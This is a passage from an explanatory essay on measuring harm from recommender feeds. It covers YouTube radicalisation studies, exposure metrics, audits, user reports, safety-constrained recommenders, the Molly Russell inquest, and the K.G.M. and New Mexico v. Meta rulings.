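That fraction can be large even when few of the milder channels' commenters go on to comment on alt-right channels. Suppose 100,000 people comment on the milder channels, and 1,000 of them later comment on alt-right channels, which have 2,000 commenters in all. Half of the alt-right channels' commenters then came from the milder channels, but they are only 1% of the milder channels' commenters. A comment is also weak evidence of belief, since some people comment to argue.

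Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also collected more than two million YouTube recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who followed them. This viewer could easily get from the Intellectual Dark Web to the alt-lite, but could reach the alt-right only through recommended channels, not recommended videos. Because the recommendations weren't personalised, they show that a route existed, but not how often YouTube recommended it to real users.

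YouTube changed its recommender that year and said it had halved the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" through recommendations. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) examined what real users saw after the change. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 American volunteers ran a browser extension that logged the pages they visited and saved the recommendations beside each YouTube video, an approach researchers often call data donation.

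Only 6% of the volunteers watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15% watched one from an "alternative" channel, which presents discredited views as marginalised ones. Some volunteers watched both kinds. Just 0.6% of volunteers accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. About 85% of video views on extremist channels came from people who already subscribed to at least one such channel.

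Critics had often said that YouTube sends people down "rabbit holes" without defining the term. Chen and colleagues defined it with four conditions and applied them one after another.

| Condition, added to those above | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
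| The person didn't subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last two conditions reasonably exclude people who had, in effect, asked for the videos. But they also exclude anyone who finds an extremist channel through a recommendation and subscribes, from that point on, however many similar videos YouTube then shows them. Chen and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound. Even 3% would be about 7.5 million people if it held for all of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users, though a single view doesn't make anyone an extremist.

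The volunteers' attitudes two years earlier strongly predicted what they watched. For an otherwise typical participant, the predicted time on alternative channels rose from 0.4 minutes a week at the lowest score for hostile sexism to 383 minutes at the highest. This suggests that people went looking for the videos. But some of them may have acquired these attitudes on YouTube before 2018, and Chen and colleagues accept that the most susceptible viewers may have been radicalised before YouTube changed its software.

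### Bots that copy a real viewer

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier studies could not isolate the recommender's effect. Browsing records usually omit what YouTube recommended, and even complete records can't show what people would have watched without recommendations. Studies that use automated accounts record the recommendations but have no real viewers for comparison.

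The study used bots that copied real people's viewing. It took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four logged-in accounts played the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then played the next 60 videos the person had watched. Of the other three, one chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random sidebar video, and one chose a random homepage video.

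On average, all three rule-following accounts ended up with less partisan videos than the person had watched. The gap was small for centrists and larger for people who watched more far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender plays, "if anything, a moderating role".

The conclusion depends on treating a person's viewing history as a record of his own preferences, but he chose those videos while YouTube was recommending videos to him. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in his sidebar are far-right and he always clicks on one of those 3. A bot that picks at random from the same sidebar gets a far-right video only a tenth of the time. The recommender then appears to moderate his viewing, although it supplied every far-right video he watched. The study compares a person who chooses among recommendations with a bot that follows them blindly, so it has no baseline for viewing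 without recommendations.

A second experiment avoids this difficulty by measuring how fast recommendations change. Accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to watching the videos in a moderate's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a small share remained on the homepage after 90. This is useful evidence on the question of recourse that Liu and Dean raised.

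The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the researchers gave every video on a channel the same political score. Still, the two later studies are good evidence that YouTube did not routinely lead moderate viewers to extremism after 2019. Its earlier effect will probably stay uncertain, because nobody outside the company can rerun the old algorithm.

Who started the process matters less for a hazard analysis. In Chen and colleagues' data, 41% of the recommendations beside an extremist video led to other extremist videos. A feed with that share of dieting videos could breach the limit in hazard H-1 even if the girl had subscribed to every channel in it.

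### The exposure rate

The simplest summary of an audit is the share of recommendations that are harmful. Felfernig, Garber and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems*, call it the Harmful Item Exposure Rate:

exposure rate = harmful items shown to all users ÷ all items shown to all users

Suppose an app shows 100 items to each of 1,000 users, and 500 of the 100,000 items shown are harmful. The exposure rate is 0.5% no matter how the harmful items are distributed among users.

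| | Spread thinly | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Users who see any harmful item | 500 | 10 |
| Harmful items for each of them | 1 | 50 |
| Share of their own feed | 1% | 50% |
| Exposure rate for the whole app | 0.5% | 0.5% |

One dieting video in a hundred probably wouldn't harm most teenagers, but fifty in a hundred could be dangerous. Real exposure may be much closer to the right-hand column, since a few of Chen and colleagues' participants did most of the extremist viewing. An auditor could instead report how many users have feeds above a set share, such as 20%. The exposure rate can also fall while the problem grows. If the girl sees 20 dieting videos among 100 on Monday and 30 among 300 on Tuesday, her rate halves even though she sees ten more dieting videos.

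The rate doesn't measure whether anyone watched the items or how they reacted. Felfernig and colleagues say that minimising it can support users' well-being. That is plausible, but it depends on whether the items cause harm, which is an assumption built into the formula.

### Who decides that an item is harmful?

The formula needs a list of harmful items, and different people would draw up different lists. Chen and colleagues combined lists from academics, journalists and groups that monitor extremism. Their combined list has 290 extremist channels, only 36% of which appeared on two or more of the original lists. It includes Stefan Molyneux's channel, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had classified as alt-lite. A viewer who moved to his channel from another alt-lite channel would therefore count as having become more extreme in the first study but not in the second.

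Classifying a single channel differently can change the totals considerably. Joe Rogan's channel accounted for 22% of the time participants spent on alternative channels, so anyone who thinks it doesn't belong in that category would get a lower figure. Labelling whole channels also means that a harmless interview counts the same as a hateful one.

Another option is to let audiences vote, as on Does the Dog Die?, the website that supplied the film data for Kovacs and colleagues. Kovacs and colleagues count a warning as present or absent if at least 75% of voters agree that it is. But for 79% of the combinations of film and warning, nobody had voted. An auditor who treated these combinations as harmless would underestimate exposure, perhaps badly for obscure films.

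Kovacs and colleagues also collected 306,111 stories from Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site where tags describe what each story contains. Stories with a pornography warning had about 35 more public likes on average than those without, while stories with a death warning had 40 fewer, so the link between warnings and popularity depends on the subject. In a test of simple algorithms on both collections, the personalised ones recommended fewer items with warnings, relative to each user's history, than algorithms that picked at random or by popularity. This is mildly reassuring, but the test did not cover any live platform.

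### Auditing by risk scenario

Anna-Katharina Meßmer and Martin Degeling propose organising audits around risk scenarios. Auditors first describe how a particular part of a platform could harm a particular group of people, then decide what to measure. This avoids asking whether an app is harmful in general, which auditors could not determine from any single number.

The dieting example could serve as one such scenario. Auditors could create several accounts with a listed age of 14 and have them watch every dieting video to the end. Other accounts with the same listed age would watch cookery videos for comparison. Each day, the auditors would record the share of dieting videos in each feed. After two weeks, they could press "not interested" on each dieting video and count how many more appear before the share returns to normal, much as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did for far-right videos.

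This audit would measure hazard H-1 directly and test whether the software corrects it as quickly as the constraint requires. For H-2, the accounts would instead search for help with an eating disorder, and the auditors would check whether the feed withholds recovery videos.

The script that auditors write for their test accounts strongly affects the result. An account that watches only dieting videos will probably get many of them, and a company could fairly reply that no real teenager behaves that way. Donated data can help auditors check this. If the records of 2,000 teenagers show that 30 of them watched much like this, the auditors know that the scenario is realistic and roughly how common it is. However, teenagers who hide an eating disorder from their parents may be especially unwilling to donate their records.

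A scenario-based audit also finds only the problems somebody thought to look for. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for a path to the alt-right because others had already described one. User complaints can point to harms that nobody had anticipated.

### What people report

Apps have buttons that let people object to a video while watching it. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) studied how people use these buttons on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with over 300 million daily users. Their data cover a month in 2022 and 7,601 people who had pressed "do not recommend" or "report" at least once. The analysis leaves out the roughly 71% of users in the original sample who had never pressed either button.

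Even in this group, 60% of people objected to fewer than one video in 1,000, and over 95% objected to fewer than one in 100. The buttons take several taps to reach, and scrolling on is easier. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a feed is safe.

Watch time can't replace the missing reports, because people watched about the same share of the videos they reported as of other videos. De Toni and colleagues suggest that a very short view could be an early sign of unwanted content. But 21% of all views in their data had no watch time, so most skips probably mean only that the viewer was bored.

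Even after reporting a video, about 8% of the users saw it again. A similar share reported a video only on the second viewing, which suggests that they had disliked it the first time but hadn't bothered to report it.

Mozilla's YouTube Regrets project collected reports of videos that people wished they hadn't watched. Such reports help identify kinds of harm, but they are a poor measure of how often each kind occurs because people choose what to report. De Toni and colleagues note that the public data are aggregated and lack user profiles. Researchers therefore can't use them to tell whether 40 regrets came from 40 people or from one.

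### What people say in surveys

A survey can also reach people who never press a feedback button. Meta's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework and the Neely Social Media Index both ask users about their experiences on social media. Survey results can differ greatly from an exposure rate even when both are accurate.

Suppose one video in 1,000 is upsetting and these videos are spread evenly. The Kuaishou users watched about 240 videos a day, or nearly 1,700 a week. Their chance of seeing no upsetting videos in a week would be 0.999 multiplied by itself about 1,700 times, or 19%. In a perfectly accurate survey, 81% of users would therefore report seeing at least one in the past week. If the same number of upsetting videos instead made up half of what a few users watched, only 0.2% of users would report seeing any. The exposure rate is 0.1% in both cases, so in the first case a company could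 publish 0.1% and a critic 81%, and both figures would be accurate.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. "Did you see anything upsetting?" includes war news that a person was glad to know about. "Did you see anything you regret watching?" includes two hours of card-trick videos. "Did anything harm you?" requires the user to judge cause and effect, which is difficult even for researchers with thousands of participants. A question about only the past week misses delayed harms, such as a loss that a user discovers six months after following bad investment advice from a feed. Answers can also include bad experiences unrelated to the recommender, such as an insulting private message.

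As with satisfaction and harm earlier, regret and unwantedness can each occur without harm, and harm can occur without either.

| What the feed showed | Unwanted at the time? | Regretted the next day? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result of a match the user had planned to watch | Yes | No, since he didn't choose it | No |
| Two hours of card tricks at 2 a.m. | No | Yes | Only if it often costs sleep |
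| Graphic news that persuades her to leave before a flood | Yes | No | No, it helped her |
| Dieting videos for the girl in December | No | No | Yes |

The first three rows give researchers a reason to ask several questions instead of one. A survey about regret or unwanted content would miss the case in the last row, however carefully they worded it. They would have to ask the user about something else, such as whether she has been skipping meals, and compare her answers with the contents of her feed.

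### A guaranteed limit on unwanted items

Some researchers have built methods that act on what users say they dislike. De Toni and colleagues use conformal risk control, a statistical procedure for keeping an average loss below a chosen limit. Their loss is the share of recommendations that a user would flag as unwanted.

The software gives each item a score and recommends only items that score above a cut-off. A higher cut-off removes more items. To choose it, engineers set aside data from n users and calculate R, the average unwanted share in those users' lists at each possible cut-off. They pick the lowest cut-off that satisfies

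n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The left-hand side is the average over n + 1 people if the next user turns out to dislike everything, so the formula allows for the worst. With data from 999 users and a limit of 1%, R can be at most about 0.9%. With only 99 users, the second term uses up the whole 1%, so R would have to be zero.

The guarantee holds for any scoring model, provided that future users resemble those in the data and that a higher cut-off never increases the unwanted share. But removing items can leave very little to recommend. If the only unwanted video has the highest score, any cut-off that removes it also removes every other video.

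De Toni and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with videos the user has already seen and not reported. Some people report a video the second time they see it, which initially broke the guarantee. The guarantee held again once the researchers reused only videos the person had spent time on. In tests on the Kuaishou data with lists of 20 videos, the method reduced unwanted content by at least the amount the researchers had specified. The lists also became somewhat less relevant, and removing all unwanted content meant removing or replacing every new video.

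This limit is closer to a safety constraint than the weighted penalties described earlier, but it applies only to the average across users. If 1,000 users each get 20 videos and the limit is 1%, the app could show ten users only unwanted videos and still comply, because 200 out of 20,000 is exactly 1%. De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that a single cut-off affects groups differently and suggest setting a separate cut-off for each user who has provided enough data.

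The girl's case shows a more serious problem. She never reports a dieting video, so her unwanted share is zero even if her feed contains nothing else. The method also counts a video as a safe replacement if she watched it for a while and didn't report it. It could therefore replace a video she disliked, such as one about recovery, with an old dieting video.

### Respecting a stated sensitivity

In *SafeCRS*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent unwanted recommendations before the user sees any. They work with conversational recommenders, in which a user describes what she wants and a language model suggests films or games. If she says she can't stand gore, the model should avoid suggesting gory titles.

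To test this, they built a benchmark called SafeRec from real requests on Reddit. It defines 20 sensitivities for films, such as avoiding gore or the death of animals, and calculates how far each of 24,408 films conflicts with each one. The calculation starts with IMDb's parental guide, which rates films from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) in five categories. Each sensitivity gives these categories different weights:

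risk = sum of (weight × severity) ÷ (3 × sum of the weights)

For someone who avoids gore, violence has a weight of 1 and frightening scenes 0.3. A film with moderate violence (2) and severe frightening scenes (3) has a risk of (2 + 0.9) ÷ 3.9 = 0.74. The cut-off is 0.66, so the film counts as unsafe for this person. With only mild frightening scenes, the risk would be 0.59 and the film would pass, unless Does the Dog Die? lists gore in it. A relevant warning on that site raises the risk to 1 whatever the other ratings. The system needs these warnings to protect someone who only wants to avoid films in which a dog dies, because IMDb has no category for that.

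Existing systems, which weren't designed for the task, did badly. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended films, 35% of its top five suggestions violated the user's sensitivity. Hao and colleagues then trained smaller models in two stages. First, the models learned from examples that filtered out unsafe films and gave the reason. Then, training rewarded them for matching films that Reddit users had suggested and penalized them for unsafe films, with a larger penalty near the top of the list. One of these models had a violation rate of 1.2%, but its top ten included about a fifth fewer of the Reddit users' suggestions than GPT-5.2's.

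A system can also have a low violation rate because it makes few valid recommendations. Hao and colleagues point out that one existing system had a rate of only 0.2% on the games part of the benchmark, but suggested hardly any games that were in the catalogue. An auditor should therefore check that a safe feed still contains something worth recommending.

Human reviewers mostly agreed with the automatic scores. They found violations in about 0.4% of the recommendations from two of the trained models. But when they checked 50 of the benchmark's test cases, they thought the films kept as safe respected the sensitivity in only 74%. The sample is small, but it suggests that people may object to films the formula classes as safe.

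The benchmark is easier than real conversation. A language model infers one sensitivity from each Reddit request, and the researchers add a ready-made sentence that states it. One user asked for something powerful after watching *Manchester by the Sea*. The model inferred that he was sensitive to portrayals of mental health, though he hadn't said so, and the researchers added a request to avoid films that stigmatise mental illness. The test mainly measures whether a system follows an explicit instruction, and Hao and colleagues agree that it doesn't fully cover subtler or unspoken concerns.

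The average also hides results for the people who may be most at risk. Only 0.8% of the film cases involve sensitivity to self-harm and suicide, which would be about ten of the 1,212 test conversations. If a model failed all ten completely, its overall violation rate would rise by less than one percentage point.

Someone recovering from an eating disorder could benefit from a system like this, because she knows what she wants to avoid and can say so. The girl in December, however, would ask for the dieting videos. Software that tried to protect her would have to infer an illness from her conversation and refuse her request, and it would sometimes mistake healthy people for ill ones. A fixed limit on dieting videos for all minors, like the one in H-1, doesn't require that inference. Auditors could test whether the limit holds by running an account that behaves as she does, watching every dieting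 video to the end and never pressing "not interested".

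## What inquests and courts have accepted as harm

Coroners, juries and judges have had to decide whether a feed harmed particular people. Audits and surveys can show what a feed contained and how its users felt about it, but they don't settle that question. The decisions in these cases show which losses people outside the industry count as harm, and how strong a causal link they require before they blame a platform.

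### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old English girl, died in November 2017. At the inquest in September 2022, the coroner Andrew Walker concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while affected by depression and "the negative effects of online content" (*Coroner finds social media contributed to 14-year-old Molly Russell's death*, 2022). He declined to record suicide as the cause because he thought it would not be safe to do so, according to the campaign group Good Law Project. An inquest establishes how someone died but doesn't decide whether anyone is legally liable.

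English coroners treat something as a cause of death if it probably made more than a minimal contribution. Walker could therefore name online content alongside Molly's depression without deciding which mattered more.

Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety*, from the family's solicitors, quotes him as saying that the platforms' algorithms sometimes resulted in "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which Molly had not requested. He also said that some sites were unsafe because they let a 14-year-old see adult content. A reliable age check might have prevented the second problem without changing the ranking, so only part of his criticism concerns recommenders.

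Good Law Project reports that the inquest heard Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in the months before her death, and that 2,100 of them, or about 13%, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. These figures count only posts she reacted to, so they don't show how many posts on these subjects the software offered her or how many she found by searching. But software that ranks by engagement would normally treat each of those 2,100 reactions as a sign that she wanted more such posts.

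Coroner Walker's account closely resembles hazard H-1 in the dieting example, where a minor's feed fills with dangerous material, and is good evidence that the worst case can happen to a real child. Walker could not compare Molly Russell's feed with one that another formula would have produced, and the inquest didn't require him to. In October 2022, he wrote to Meta, Pinterest, Twitter, Snapchat and the UK government about preventing future deaths. He recommended that the government consider an independent regulator and new laws to protect children from harmful content, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022).

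### A verdict about design, not posts

A claim based on the posts Molly saw would be hard to bring in the United States, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. A young woman known in court papers as K.G.M. therefore based her Los Angeles case on how the platforms were designed. She claimed that Meta, YouTube's owner Google and other companies had negligently built products that addicted her as a child, and had failed to warn of the danger. She said this contributed to her anxiety and depression.

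The companies blamed the content for K.G.M.'s injury, which would have defeated her claim. Meta argued that infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts as the user moves down the page, merely led her to other people's posts. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to end the case on that ground. She reasoned that a feature can harm a user by drawing her into compulsive viewing, even if the posts also played a part. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that autoplay contributed to her addiction, and an expert was ready to testify that such features can cause such harm. K.G.M. had also said that she used Instagram instead of Facebook because she liked the content. Kuhl accepted that this might be relevant to the cause of K.G.M.'s injury, but there was also evidence that Instagram's features affected her continued use.

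The jury had to decide whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing harm. In California, this means a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Jurors could therefore find the companies liable even if they believed that upsetting posts, or anything else in K.G.M.'s life, had also contributed.

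In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that YouTube was negligent in its "design or operation", should have known of the danger to minors, and failed to warn users adequately (Los Angeles Superior Court, *Verdict Form — YouTube*, 2026). It found that both the negligence and the failure to warn were substantial factors in harming K.G.M. The court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) records the same finding about Meta's negligence over Instagram. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from her lawyers, Social Media Victims Law Center. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million.

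None of the seven questions on YouTube's verdict form named a feature. Before the trial, Google had asked Kuhl to rule separately on content recommendations, autoplay and curated feeds, but California procedure doesn't let a judge rule on only part of a claim. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether the jurors blamed the ranking, autoplay or something else in the design.

In June 2026, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", and noted that the jury was repeatedly told not to consider content (Insurance Journal, 2026). A judge reviewing a verdict decides whether the jury had enough evidence to reach it, even if she would have decided the case differently. Both companies said they would appeal, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta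 And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, and Meta's spokesperson said the bar for overturning a verdict is very high.

Separating design from content works reasonably well for features like autoplay, which can keep someone awake whatever is playing. It works less well for infinite scroll, which needs content to have its effect, since nobody would scroll for hours through blank pages. Ranking is even harder to separate, because all it does is choose content. If the girl in the dieting example sued on K.G.M.'s theory, her lawyers would have to stress how long she watched, even though the content may have mattered more to her health. Content was central to the coroner's account of Molly Russell's death.

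### How a jury counted 75,000 violations

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In the first of the trial's two parts, which ended in March 2026, a jury considered whether Meta had broken consumer protection law by misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for young people. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid explains how the jury counted the violations.

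The jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform but would not have if they had known its alleged risks. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. For comparison, Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024.

Biedscheid calls this count a "measure of harm", but it mainly measures deception. A boy who made friends on Instagram and slept well would count as a violation if an honest warning would have kept him away, while a girl who became ill would not count if she would have joined whatever the warning said. The loss being counted is the chance to make an informed choice. Stakeholders could reasonably include that loss on a list of accidents, but it would need a separate entry from illness.

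### From injured teenagers to a public nuisance

Biedscheid heard the second part of the case without a jury in May and ruled on 6 August. He had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which New Mexico law defines as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. The traditional examples are blocked roads and polluted rivers. More than 40 states and 1,300 school districts have sued social media companies on this theory, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*.

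A nuisance is public when it interferes with a right the whole community shares, and injuring many people isn't enough. In an example Biedscheid quotes, pollution that prevents a hundred landowners along a stream from using the water on their land causes only private injuries. If the pollution also kills the fish in a navigable stream, it becomes a public nuisance because everyone in the community loses the right to fish there.

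Meta argued that its apps are private services, but Biedscheid replied that they affect public institutions. An assistant principal testified that pupils constantly checked social media in class, and a former principal said she spent lunchtimes reporting problems to Instagram when she should have been supervising children. A psychiatrist described children sleeping in emergency room corridors while they waited for a psychiatric bed. Police officers spent time on poor-quality reports from Meta about child abuse material.

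He also found that Meta's conduct is a nuisance because it endangers the health of the whole community. He relied on a 1940 case where New Mexico's Supreme Court held that an unqualified person who practised medicine could be a public nuisance. The threat in that case had no connection with land or a public place, so he concluded that a nuisance doesn't need one.

This is the most developed legal definition so far of harm by a platform to a community. It covers people who have never opened the app, such as a depressed teenager who waits longer for treatment because the clinics are full. It also removes the need to add up thousands of individual injuries. But skiing and driving burden hospitals too, and both are accepted, so the definition depends heavily on the word "unreasonable". Biedscheid treated the 75,000 violations the jury found as evidence that Meta's conduct was unreasonable.

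Judge Biedscheid took his main comparison from Meta. The company had likened itself to a factory that pollutes the air, arguing that a court may stop the emissions but may not demolish the factory or interfere with what it makes. He accepted this. In his version, the platforms are the factory, the posts and adverts are its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children are the pollution.

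The comparison to pollution fits a notification that wakes a child at midnight, because Meta can stop sending it without changing any post. It fits a feed of dieting videos badly, because the videos would be the product and the eating disorder the pollution, and a company could hardly reduce the disorder without changing how it distributes the videos.

### What Meta's own figures showed

Some of the strongest evidence in the case came from inside Meta. A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control and that interferes with their lives, and that 7.4% used the app late at night, when it would likely cut into most people's sleep. According to another expert's account of Meta's data, the 1% of New Mexico teenagers who spent the most time on Facebook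 used it for at least 290 minutes a day.

These figures show that the company had identified a problem and could measure it. They aren't diagnoses, and they don't show how many of these teenagers would have stayed up late with a television or a different app.

The documents on suggested accounts are more directly relevant to recommenders. In June 2019, Meta's internal tests found that people who followed minors' accounts received suggestions for similar ones, and that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. An employee wrote in October 2020 that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.

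The 26% would be more informative alongside the equivalent figure for ordinary adults, and the 80% comes from an internal chat message. Still, the causal path is much shorter than for depression. The software suggests a child's account to an adult, the adult makes contact, and abuse may follow. The system state that precedes the loss is also easy to define and count, as it is when a car follows a lorry too closely. Biedscheid concluded that recommended connections between adults and adolescents created the most significant harm in this area.

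He cleared WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, because it recommends neither posts nor people. The distinction makes legal sense, but WhatsApp and Instagram differ in too many other ways to offer a good comparison between recommenders and other software. One psychiatrist had testified that predators use WhatsApp to reach children.

### The dispute over causation

New Mexico relied heavily on Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, to show that social media was damaging mental health across the state. Ward estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. He also estimated what share of several problems would disappear without it.

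| Problem among young people in New Mexico | Share that Ward attributed to social media |
|---|---|
| Disordered eating (middle school only) | 40% |
| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | 15% |

The usual formula for such a share is

attributable share = p(R − 1) ÷ (1 + p(R − 1))

where p is the proportion of people exposed to the suspected cause, and R is how many times as likely they are to have the problem because of it. In an invented example, 60% of teenagers use social media heavily and this makes them 1.6 times as likely to be depressed. The share is 0.36 ÷ 1.36, or 26%. But if half of the extra risk exists because depressed teenagers turn to their phones, R is really 1.3 and the share drops to 15%.

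The argument therefore depends on whether R measures cause or only correlation. Ward adjusted for the other factors recorded in the state's 2023 youth survey and drew on published studies, favoring those with strong designs. A survey taken at one time can't establish whether heavy use or depression came first, and its data can't be used to adjust for factors it didn't cover.

Three of Meta's experts, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testified that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. A fourth, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's calculations. Both sides also presented evidence of other influences on young people's mental health, from genes to neighbourhood conditions. The psychologist Jean Twenge, testifying for the state, replied that most studies that follow teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression,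 and that experiments show people become less lonely and depressed when they cut down.

Biedscheid sided with the state. He found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete and the other three experts' approach too restrictive, and he noted that none of the three regularly treats patients. He preferred witnesses who had considered the evidence as a whole.

That is a fair answer to a demand for certainty, because a civil court usually needs to decide only what is more likely than not. The experts and the judge could both be right, since they applied different standards. But considering more evidence doesn't help if most of it shares the same bias. Experience with patients doesn't help much either, because a psychiatrist sees the children who became ill but few of those who used Instagram just as much and stayed well.

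The experiments Twenge mentioned are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Suppose that 30% of teenagers have symptoms of depression and that life without social media would spare 26% of those teenagers. If everyone's symptoms shifted equally along a bell curve, the average would have to fall by about 0.24 standard deviations. In the large trial before the 2020 election, quitting Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations. The effect implied by Ward's figure is about four times as large. The two results don't contradict each other, because five extra weeks away from one app is very different from an adolescence without any social media.

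Biedscheid wrote in his ruling that, even without the percentages, features that display popularity and encourage use at all hours were highly likely to cause more anxiety, depression and lost sleep. That is plausible, especially for sleep, but it doesn't show how many teenagers would be affected.

Meta also argued that it shouldn't be held responsible for problems with many causes. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% used TikTok, 50% used Instagram and 20% used Facebook. Biedscheid accepted that other companies and other hardships contributed. But under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, a cause need not be the only explanation for a harm, as long as it is a significant link to the harm. He also applied the "eggshell plaintiff" rule, which makes a defendant responsible for injuring someone fragile even if a healthier person would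 have suffered less, much as hazard analysis plans for the worst case.

### What the judge ordered

Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, on top of the jury's $375 million. Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment, and the rest covers screening, prevention, referrals and administration. The amount is an estimate of what these services will cost, not of how much harm Meta did. The judge started from the state's figures, cut the period from 15 years to five, and reduced the total because other companies share responsibility. KSL reports that Meta plans to appeal.

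He also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 in New Mexico, which will last for five years.

| Feature | Order |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | Send none from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, with exceptions such as messages from connected users |
| Counts of likes | Hide them unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Total time | Allow no more than 90 hours a month across both platforms |
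| Suggested accounts | Never recommend a minor's account to an unconnected adult |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
| Recommended posts and videos | No change, but explain to new users what "rabbit holes" are and how to reset the algorithm |

Several of these orders are safety constraints in Leveson's sense, because Meta must obey them however much engagement it loses. The time limit averages three hours a day. A teenager who spends 290 minutes a day on Facebook would reach it after about 19 days, but it would not protect a girl who watches dieting videos for two hours a day.

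### Why he left the algorithms alone

Biedscheid accepted that content recommendations can create harmful feedback loops. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, also told him that Meta could use different goals, such as education, well-being or long-term value to the user. Yet Biedscheid granted no relief on the design of Meta's algorithms.

One reason was that the state's requests were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He rejected its proposal for an independent monitor on similar grounds. Someone who monitors a factory measures known pollutants against a set level, he wrote, but this monitor would have had to choose both the pollutants and the levels. The lack of an agreed list of hazards weakened the state's case. A request to keep dieting videos below a stated share of a minor's feed would at least have been measurable.

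It would probably have failed anyway. Biedscheid thought that the state's requests would directly change how Meta displays content, and so would likely violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also thought they would interfere unreasonably with the business. The whole industry uses autoplay and infinite scroll, he noted, but Meta was the only company in the case, so a ban could damage it without affecting its competitors. He wanted legislatures or regulators to deal with those features. The European Commission is already pursuing addictive design under EU law.

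The two American judges treated infinite scroll differently. Kuhl separated it from content and let a jury hold Meta liable for its effects. Biedscheid also held Meta liable for the effects of its design, but he did not order a change to infinite scroll because he considered it too closely tied to content. American courts may therefore make a company pay for a feature's effects while leaving the feature in place.

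The order on suggested accounts is an exception because it restricts what a recommender may produce, although Biedscheid doesn't describe it as an exception. The state could ask for a simple rule because everyone agreed on the loss, and compliance can be checked without deciding which posts are harmful.

### From one case to a ranking rule

A trial can examine one person's life far more closely than a survey of thousands can. Jurors can hear from the plaintiff, her family and opposing experts, and conclude that a product probably contributed to her illness, but they can't estimate how many other people it has affected. K.G.M.'s case was one of a few test cases from among thousands of lawsuits, so even ten verdicts like hers would not give a rate of injury. The New Mexico ruling covers a whole state, but there was no similar state without Instagram to compare it with.

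Neither court compared one ranking formula with another, so the rulings don't help determine whether K.G.M. would have been less ill if Meta had halved the weight on comments in 2018. A ranking team would learn more from company documents disclosed in lawsuits, such as the tests of suggested accounts or the Project Mercury quitting study, than from the verdicts.

Further verdicts have been slow to arrive because most later cases have settled. A second Los Angeles trial was due to test the claims of two teenagers known as S.J. and K.D.B. K.D.B. said that Instagram and Facebook had caused mental health problems and disordered eating (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). Jury selection began in late October 2026, but all the companies had settled by 2 November (Jones, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). The first school district chosen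 for trial had also settled.

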